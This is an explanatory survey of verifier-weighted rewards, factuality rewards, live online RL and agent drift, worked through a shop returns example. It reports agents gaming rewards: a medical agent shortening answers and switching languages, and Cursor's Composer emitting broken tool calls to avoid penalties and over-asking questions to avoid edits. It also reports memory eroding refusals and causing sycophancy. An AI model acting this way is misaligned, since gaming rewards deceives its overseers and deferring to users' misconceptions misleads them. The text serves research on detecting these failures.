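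Some answers can be checked by calculation. Suppose a customer returns a lamp listed at \$50. When she bought it, the shop took 10% off the price and then subtracted a \$5 coupon, so her refund is $50 \times 0.9 - 5 = 40$ dollars. Of eight responses, five subtract the coupon before applying the discount and get \$40.50, while three correctly give \$40.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add a checking step for cases like this. A second language model, the verifier, reads the problem and one response and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. An interpreter runs the program. If its output matches the response's answer, the response passes ($v_i = 1$); otherwise it doesn't ($v_i = 0$). Its number of votes is

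$$w_i = (1 - v_i) \cdot 1 + v_i \cdot \omega,$$

where $\omega$ is the weight of a verified response. The answer with the most votes becomes the presumed right one:

$$\tilde a = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

Suppose two of the three correct responses pass, none of the wrong ones do, and $\omega = 5$. The wrong answer gets $5 \times 1 = 5$ votes and the right one gets $2 \times 5 + 1 = 11$. All three responses with the answer \$40 earn the reward, including the one that didn't pass. With $\omega = 2$, the vote would be tied at five each.

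The verifier can make mistakes too. If it wrongly passed two of the five bad responses, \$40.50 would win by 13 votes to 11. In one of the paper's tests, the verifier classified only 73.2% of responses correctly. A weight of 5 or 10 worked better than discarding every unverified response, probably because correct responses that the verifier missed still had some influence.

#### What the checks gained

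Liao and colleagues compared their method, T³RL, with ordinary majority-vote training on three sets of competition-style problems. AIME 2024, the hardest, has 30 problems.

| Model | AIME 2024: vote / T³RL | AMC: vote / T³RL | MATH-500: vote / T³RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% / 20.8% | 48.9% / 50.9% | 73.0% / 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5% / 4.1% | 28.6% / 30.7% | 63.2% / 65.0% |
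| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% / 40.0% | 71.7% / 74.2% | 88.4% / 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5% / 8.3% | 16.9% / 19.9% | 40.0% / 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% / 17.1% | 31.3% / 34.2% | 61.6% / 63.3% |

T³RL did better in all 15 comparisons, but most of the gains are small. The largest relative gain, 31.6%, amounts to about one and a half of the 30 AIME problems. Liao and colleagues also took some of the majority-vote scores from the original TTRL paper instead of rerunning the method. This can affect the comparison, since they give Llama-3.2-3B a majority-vote score of 61.6% on MATH-500, while Lin and colleagues report 52.1%.

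Running code accounts for about half of the AIME gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A verifier that judged the responses without running anything raised the score from 15.8% to 18.3%, and adding the interpreter raised it to 20.8%. The checks also saved computation. T³RL reached 20% with 16 responses per problem, using about 60% fewer tokens than majority voting with 64.

Verification grounds the reward only if the verifier does some work independently of the answer it checks. A verifier with half a billion parameters often wrote programs that simply printed the answer it was supposed to check, so they always agreed with the response, right or wrong. A similarly small model scored lower on all three benchmarks with this verifier than with majority voting.

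Where the tool ran also mattered. When Liao and colleagues let the model itself run code while answering and then took a majority vote on the results, training worked less well than with ordinary voting. They think that the model's mistakes in using the tool got mixed up with its mistakes in reasoning, and that the vote rewarded both.

The clearest benefit was on logic puzzles about two characters, where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The verifier translated each proposed solution into logical constraints, and the program Z3 checked whether they held. The untrained model solved 52.1% of the puzzles. Majority-vote training lowered this to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%.

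### Weighting votes by the model's confidence

SCOPE, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, developed, also gives some responses more votes than others, but it uses the model's confidence instead of a tool. At each token, it takes the $k$ tokens the model considers most likely and computes

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln P(j).$$

This value is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, because the other top tokens then have very small probabilities. With $k = 2$, a split of 99% and 1% gives 2.31, while an even split gives 0.69. SCOPE averages these values within each reasoning step, then across all the steps, and gives the response that many votes.

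The three correct refund responses beat the five wrong ones only if their average confidence is more than 1.67 times as high. If the model is just as confident when it subtracts the coupon first, SCOPE picks the wrong answer, \$40.50. The confidence scores come from the same model as the answers, so they add no outside evidence.

SCOPE also divides the responses into groups and gives each group its own presumed answer, based on a random sample of all the responses. The presumed answer can differ between groups, so a minority answer still has a chance of being rewarded.

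SCOPE's gains over majority voting were similar in size to those from tool verification. It raised the average score on four benchmarks from 37% to 41.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 58.2% to 62.2% for Qwen3-8B. Confidence weights added little by themselves. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.5% with majority voting, 16.7% with confidence weights alone, 20.4% with groups alone and 22.5% with both.

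In another test with this model, SCOPE's presumed answers were right 30.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% for majority voting. Most of the presumed answers were wrong, even though training with SCOPE improved the model. Earlier work also found that models sometimes improve with incorrect rewards, so a rising score is not good evidence that the rewards were right.

### From calculations to facts

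The refund calculation and the logic puzzles are easy to check because the question contains everything needed for the answer. Suppose the customer hadn't mentioned the order of the discount and the coupon, and the shop's terms say that the coupon comes off first. Her refund would then be \$40.50, but a Python program that applies the discount first would still output \$40 and verify the wrong answer.

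Voting is also riskier for facts than for arithmetic. Arithmetic slips may lead to many different wrong answers, which split the vote, but a model tends to repeat the same outdated answer when a fact has changed since training. An agent that learned the 30-day returns period from old documents may therefore give that wrong answer in nearly every vote.

One alternative is to ignore how common an answer is. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a method for questions such as whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative. The method lists each distinct answer once and tests whether the material contains evidence for one over another. For the returns period, it would compare "30 days" and "14 days" using the wording of the policy, however many responses gave "30 days". This can work only if the correct answer appears in at least one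 response and the policy is in the material.

#### Rewarding support in documents

A more direct approach is to let the agent search for documents and reward it for claims that they support. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a medical question-answering agent in this way. It searched a collection of research abstracts and textbooks. A checking model then split the draft answer into $K$ claims and labelled each as supported, neutral or contradicted by the retrieved text. The reward was

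$$R = r_{\text{base}}(1 + \phi) + P, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the checker's confidence and $s_k$ is 1 for a supported claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one. $P$ is a penalty for bad formatting and very short answers. The base reward $r_{\text{base}}$ comes mostly from comparing the answer with a reference answer, so this method isn't designed for questions with unknown answers.

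With a strong checker based on GPT-4o-mini, 86.1% of the agent's claims had support. But the agent had started giving extremely short answers. The formula encourages this because one fully supported claim gives $\phi = 1$, while adding a neutral claim lowers $\phi$ to 0.5. When Ji and colleagues blocked this shortcut, the agent stopped searching. When they blocked that too, it switched to languages other than English, which the checker's instructions didn't cover.

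A local classifier found support for only 54% of the claims, but the agent trained with it gave answers slightly closer to those written by physicians. Its answers had a similarity score of 0.600, compared with 0.591 for the agent trained with the strong checker, so the strong checker's much higher support rate didn't make the answers better.

Ji and colleagues designed the base reward so that a wrong answer couldn't earn anything through support alone. However, their formula also rewards length. An answer of at least 80 characters gets a base reward of about 0.17 even if it shares no words with the reference, and full support doubles this to 0.33. A correct answer with full support gets 2, so the agent still has a strong incentive to answer correctly. But without a reference answer, only support would matter.

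A reward can also encourage answers that are too long. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines several methods, including *FactGRPO*, which rewards supported claims whether or not they address the question. Its reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. For every method that gave long responses, about two fifths of those responses contained such claims. An agent that states the wrong returns period for a kettle could still earn this kind of reward by adding ten correct facts about the kettle.

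*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) addresses a case like the shop's, in which customer-support agents learn from replies by human operators who are sometimes wrong. The agent gets credit for including an operator's claim only if sources it can access confirm the claim. The agent's own claims must also agree with evidence it retrieved during the conversation. The credit gives the agent a reason to include useful information instead of making only a few safe statements.

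An agent shouldn't be able to tamper with the evidence used to reward it. *SEEDS* (2026) describes rewarding search agents based only on text inserted by the environment, so an agent can't get credit for writing its own "search result". But the reward also relies on labels that identify the relevant documents, and a deployed agent wouldn't have those labels.

As with stored memories, an answer can be wrong even when a genuine document supports it, so "30 days" supported by the March policy would earn the full reward. The agent also chooses what to search for, so training could make it more likely to look for pages that agree with the answer it was already going to give, unless the reward also depends on finding the policy currently in force.

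### Retraining on live use

A company with many users can reward an agent for how they respond. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, does this with two of its models. One is Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for making no suggestion. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on average

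$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make one only if $p$ is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often. Multiplying the two ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) suggests that they accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer unwanted ones to reject.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated March 2026 by the site Daily Dose of DS), describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. Like Settlement, the system tests the updated model before keeping it, in this case on Cursor's own benchmarks.

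In Cursor's comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor doesn't report whether the code had fewer errors.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formatted command to read a file. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the agent has a 70% chance of failing. Trying the task gives an average reward of −0.4, while a broken call gives 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

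Composer also began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward included no penalty for asking too many, and the share of responses with edits started to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and will complain. That is plausible for a coding agent that keeps asking questions instead of writing code. But users can only react to errors they notice, and a bug in an edit may go unnoticed for months. This kind of reward would work even less well for the shop, because a customer who is wrongly told she has 30 days to return her kettle will probably be happier with the conversation than one who is correctly told she has 14.

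## Measuring drift in facts and in conduct

If customers like hearing that they have 30 days to return an item, the shop can't use their satisfaction to check whether its agent still gets the returns policy right. The shop needs a test with known answers that it can repeat as the agent changes.

### A test the shop can repeat

In March, the shop could write several hundred questions about its policies, products and past orders, and save a copy of the agent as the no-adaptation baseline. On the first of every month, the current agent and the saved copy would both answer the questions, using the same policy pages and order database. If both do worse in July, the cause is probably something they share, such as a broken search tool. If only the current agent does worse, the cause is probably something it has learned since March. Luo and colleagues' harm measure $H$ also relies on subtracting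 a baseline.

The agent must not learn from the test. If it saves the questions in its notes or trains on them, its score can rise while its other answers get worse. The shop can prevent this by testing a temporary copy and deleting it afterward. The shop also has to keep the questions out of the documents and conversations the agent learns from.

The questions stay the same, but the shop has to update the answers when its policies change. On 15 June, the correct returns period for a new order changes from 30 days to 14. The shop should also keep the old answer, with its dates, because it helps explain mistakes. An agent that answers "30 days" in July is probably out of date, while one that answers "21 days" has probably made the number up. The answers to questions about the past, such as what the agent told a customer in March, don't change.

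Each month the shop should also save the agent's whole state, including its notes and any changed weights. If the July test goes badly, the shop can restore the June state and look for the update that did the damage. If the agent made 100 updates in between and the shop saved a state after each one, testing the halfway state shows which half contains the bad update. Repeating this finds the update in at most seven tests, provided the damage is clear and doesn't go away by itself. Restoring the June state also removes whatever the agent learned correctly in the meantime, so the shop needs the original records to recover it.

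Slow damage takes a long run to detect, as Luo and colleagues found with models trained on their own text. The test therefore has to cover about as much use as the agent will get between resets.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the agent answers 95% of the questions correctly in March, and the shop wants to notice if this falls to 92%. With 100 questions, the difference is only three answers, which could easily be chance. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The number of questions per round is then about

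$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{d^2},$$

where $d = 0.03$ is the change to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two requirements. $V$ is the variance that each question adds to the comparison between rounds.

If the shop writes fresh questions every month, chance affects the two rounds separately and their variances add up:

$$V = 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.92 \times 0.08 = 0.1211.$$

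This gives about 1,055 questions per round. If the shop repeats the same questions, only those whose results change affect the comparison. Suppose 4% go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Then

$$V = 0.04 + 0.01 - 0.03^2 = 0.0491,$$

and about 430 questions are enough.

This saving depends on the agent answering consistently, but identical runs in Jayaram and colleagues' tests disagreed on many tasks. If 7% of the shop's questions went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy would still fall by three points, but the shop would need about 950 questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results would reduce the noise.

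Monthly testing also produces false alarms. If each test had a 5% chance of one, twelve independent tests would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The shop could use a stricter threshold, or confirm a bad result with fresh questions before it restores an old state.

An average also hides single mistakes, since one question in 430 moves the score by less than a quarter of a point. The shop should therefore check its most important facts separately and ask about each in several ways.

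### Measuring distance from the record

Writing all these questions takes work, so it would be convenient to compare the agent's memory with the original record automatically. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, from March 2026, proposes a measure for this as part of its Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework, or SSGM. The measure defines semantic drift as

$$\delta(M_T, K_{\text{true}}) = 1 - \text{sim}\big(E(M_T), E(K_{\text{true}})\big),$$

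where $M_T$ is the memory after $T$ updates, $K_{\text{true}}$ is the reference record, $E$ turns each into an embedding, and sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings. In the paper's example, a user likes mildly spicy food. After several rewrites, her stored preference is for very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

An embedding that just counts words shows what the formula can miss. Suppose the record reads "returns are accepted within 14 days of delivery". If the memory has 30 instead of 14, seven of the eight words match, and the drift is $1 - 7/8 = 0.125$. If the memory instead adds "not" before "accepted", the drift is only $1 - 8/\sqrt{8 \times 9} \approx 0.057$, although the policy now means the opposite. The correct paraphrase "customers have two weeks to send items back" shares no words with the record and gets a drift of 1.

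A trained embedding model would handle the paraphrase much better. But it tends to place texts on the same subject close together, and changing a number or adding "not" hardly changes the subject. Such errors are even harder to see when the formula compares an entire memory with an entire record. With word counts, one wrong number in a memory of 1,000 different words gives a drift of 0.001.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* suggests measuring drift against a log of raw observations that nobody can alter. The shop's log would contain both the March policy and the June policy, so a memory that correctly holds only the June policy could seem to have drifted. The framework also rejects new entries that contradict a protected set of core facts. If "30 days" is in that set, the agent can't learn the new period until someone updates the set.

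SSGM would limit drift by regularly repairing the memory from the log. If each rewrite adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total can reach $T\epsilon$ after $T$ rewrites. Repairs after every $N$ rewrites would keep it near $N\epsilon$, plus any error the repair leaves behind. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the repairs work. The paper has no experiments and leaves the limit on drift as a hypothesis for others to test.

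### What the *Agent Drift* simulation can support

Another approach is to monitor whether an agent still behaves as it did at the start. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve measures of this into an Agent Stability Index. They include how similarly the agent answers equivalent questions, which tools it uses and in what order, how well several agents cooperate, and how often people have to intervene. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions counts as drift.

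According to the paper, drift reduces task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, a fall of about 37 percentage points, or 42% in relative terms. Detectable drift appears after a median of 73 interactions, and human interventions rise from 0.31 to 0.98 per task.

All these numbers come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, which used the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models. The simulation's settings determined which answers were correct. How fast drift occurs and how much harm it does therefore depend on the simulation's assumptions, and its parameters are available only on request. The limitations section misleadingly describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services.

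The comparison is also partly circular. Rath classified systems as drifting if their index was below 0.70, but the index includes the rate of human intervention, so systems that need more help are more likely to be classified as drifting. The results for remedies also need caution. In the simulation, summarising an agent's history every 50 turns reduced drift by 51.9%, but Zhang and colleagues found that repeated consolidation lowered the task success of real models.

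Some of the twelve measures could still be useful on real logs. For example, tracking tool use would have revealed that Mirtaheri and colleagues' database agent had started skipping its queries. But a stable agent can still be wrong. If an agent kept answering "30 days" after June, when the correct answer had changed to 14, it would look perfectly consistent, and an agent that updated its answer would seem to have drifted.

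### True memories can lead to bad conduct

A shop's customer service agent could pass every factual test and still treat customers or the shop worse than before. Suppose its memory correctly records that it gave a customer an unjustified refund and that she rated the conversation five stars. If the agent concludes that refunds earn good ratings, it may start offering them to everyone. Checking the record against the transcript won't prevent this, because the record is correct.

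*Your Agent May Misevolve* tested this kind of shortcut with the memory system AgentNet, which retrieves past successes and failures for each new task. The tests covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw a history of actions and ratings, then received a request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In one case, the medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to stay calm and breathe deeply.

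Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, none of the seven models tested ever did, so the memory clearly caused the behaviour. But the researchers wrote the histories by hand to make the shortcut tempting, so the rate doesn't measure how often agents would develop such habits in ordinary use.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A trial that stopped at round 50 would have missed the problem. Each test used only ten requests, so it could reveal a large change like this one but not a small one.

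Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals. The researchers let SE-Agent, a coding agent, work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful programs. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as the model, it refused 99.4% of these requests before it had the strategies and 54.4% afterward. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25% of requests made afterward led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

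Reminding agents to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the damage, but most of it remained. Refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. In the tests of shortcuts, the average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

#### Safety after ordinary tasks

An agent's conduct can get worse even if its memory contains nothing about harmful requests or customer ratings. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. They used Agent Workflow Memory, with a fixed set of workflows, and ReasoningBank, which keeps adding strategies from the agent's successes and failures.

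With Agent Workflow Memory, all seven models carried out a larger share of harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On 100 harmful browser tasks, the increase ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17% to 23%. A rise in all 21 comparisons is hard to explain by chance, though six extra tasks for one model could be chance.

A longer prompt might also weaken a model's attention to its safety instructions. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the ReasoningBank memories and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table shows how often the agents carried out harmful requests.

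| Model | Browser: no memory | Browser: memory | Browser: longer instructions | Household: no memory | Household: memory | Household: longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
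| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Length alone had little effect. The longer instructions may not have been entirely neutral, though, because they added clarifications and constraints. On household tasks, they made Claude and Qwen3-235B safer than they were without memory.

Human annotators examined cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Many of the memories described steps that were harmless in the original task but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting something. Others contained generic instructions for completing tasks. In 18 to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so part of the rise in harmful actions came from agents becoming more competent rather than less cautious.

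Zhao and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B with ReasoningBank for more than 800 steps, during which the rate of harmful actions rose from about 52% to 55%. By the sample-size formula above, a single comparison on the test's 657 cases could reliably detect a three-point change only if fewer than about 8% of the cases changed outcome. However, the rate stayed above its starting level in later checks, so chance is a less likely explanation.

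Agents in deployment will also receive harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added memories of 50 such tasks. The agents became less safe when they had memories of carrying out the tasks. Memories of refusing them limited this loss of safety, but the agents then completed fewer ordinary tasks. The shop could face the same trade-off if its agent remembered refusing many refunds and began to reject valid ones.

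### Adding an outside supervisor

A second model could watch for these changes while the agent learns. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on models that train their own weights through self-play. In the two systems it used, Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) and R-Zero, a model invents tasks and tries to solve them, a program checks whether each solution works, and the model learns from the results.

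ANCHOR's supervisor, a separate Qwen3 model, reads the tasks, plans, reasoning, answers and check results, and points out mistakes and risks without giving solutions. ANCHOR then adds a summary of this feedback to the instructions for the next training step. For comparison, Shi and colleagues also trained models with a fixed set of safety rules in the instructions.

The table gives results for three of the six models. "Attacks" is the average rate at which harmful requests succeeded, so lower is better. "Shortcuts resisted" comes from a test of the reward hacking described in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, and higher is better.

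| Model and measure | Before self-play | Self-play alone | Fixed rules | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR, Coder 3B: attacks | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| AZR, Coder 3B: shortcuts resisted | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| AZR, Coder 7B: attacks | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| AZR, Coder 7B: shortcuts resisted | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| R-Zero, 8B: attacks | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
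| R-Zero, 8B: shortcuts resisted | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

ANCHOR helped R-Zero's 8B model most. All the published shortcut scores are multiples of 1/41, so the test probably has 41 cases. If so, the model resisted the shortcut in 30 cases with ANCHOR and in 18 with fixed rules. AZR's 3B model benefited much less, and its attack rate remained well above the original level. Self-play had also made the R-Zero model safer on one measure and much less safe on the other, so a single safety score would have been misleading.

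Across all six models, ANCHOR beat the fixed rules in 25 of 30 comparisons. The five losses were all in coding or mathematics. For example, AZR's 7B Coder model scored 37.5% in mathematics with ANCHOR and 38.9% with fixed rules.

Feedback on the results of running the code mattered most. Removing it lowered performance by an average of 14.3% across the five measures, while removing feedback on the model's reasoning lowered it by 6.2%. Reviewing 30 to 40% of the material gave nearly the full benefit. Shi and colleagues tested ANCHOR only on weight training, so the results don't show whether a supervisor could prevent the problems that Zhao and colleagues found in text memory.

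### Remembering what the user believes

Memories about a user can affect both an agent's facts and its conduct. Suppose a customer says she is entitled to 30 days, the agent corrects her, and the memory system stores only "the customer believes she has 30 days". The memory is accurate, but it may lead the agent to agree with her next time. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it memory-induced sycophancy when a stored belief or personal detail makes a model's answer less objective.

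The strongest evidence comes from Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*. They took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral ones, and generated a conversation for each in which a user expresses a misconception that favours a wrong answer. A model then answered the question with no earlier conversation, with the full conversation, or with what a commercial memory system had extracted from it. These are the accuracy scores for GPT-5.2, averaged over five runs:

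| Earlier conversation provided as | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| Full conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Mem0 memories | 85.7% | 55.7% |
| MemOS memories | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Zep memories | 85.7% | 78.6% |

Compared with the full conversation, Mem0 reduced accuracy by 34 points on the moral questions (about 68 of 200) but only 2.2 points on the science and medical questions (about 9 of 398). When GPT-5.2 had answered a moral question correctly without any conversation, it switched to the user's preferred wrong answer 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with Mem0.

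The moral questions came from cases with broad agreement about the right action. Even so, a model might reasonably consider a user's stated values when answering them, which it shouldn't do when asked about a medicine. The large effect is therefore good evidence that the model defers to the user, but weaker evidence that it became less accurate about facts.

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to memory extraction, which often keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's correction. With Mem0, models switched answers on moral questions about as often when the assistant had challenged the misconception as when it had supported it. But if the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The prompt also contributed, with models switching on 21.4% of moral questions when it presented the full conversation as a set of memories, compared with 12.6% when it presented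 the conversation with minimal instructions.

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss of factual accuracy. Small language models played students and asked larger models, their teachers, about facts the students didn't know. Students whose teacher had access to a user's history ended up 10.5% less accurate on average than those whose teacher didn't. The experiment included no human students, who might be better or worse at noticing mistakes.

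The most effective remedy in Bensal and colleagues' tests was to replace Mem0's short memories with a summary of what both the user and the assistant had said. This raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on moral questions from 56% to 83% and its score on a separate test of long-conversation recall from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions raised accuracy on moral questions only to 69.5% and slightly lowered the recall score. The summaries have no way to reconcile new information with old, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as conversations accumulate.
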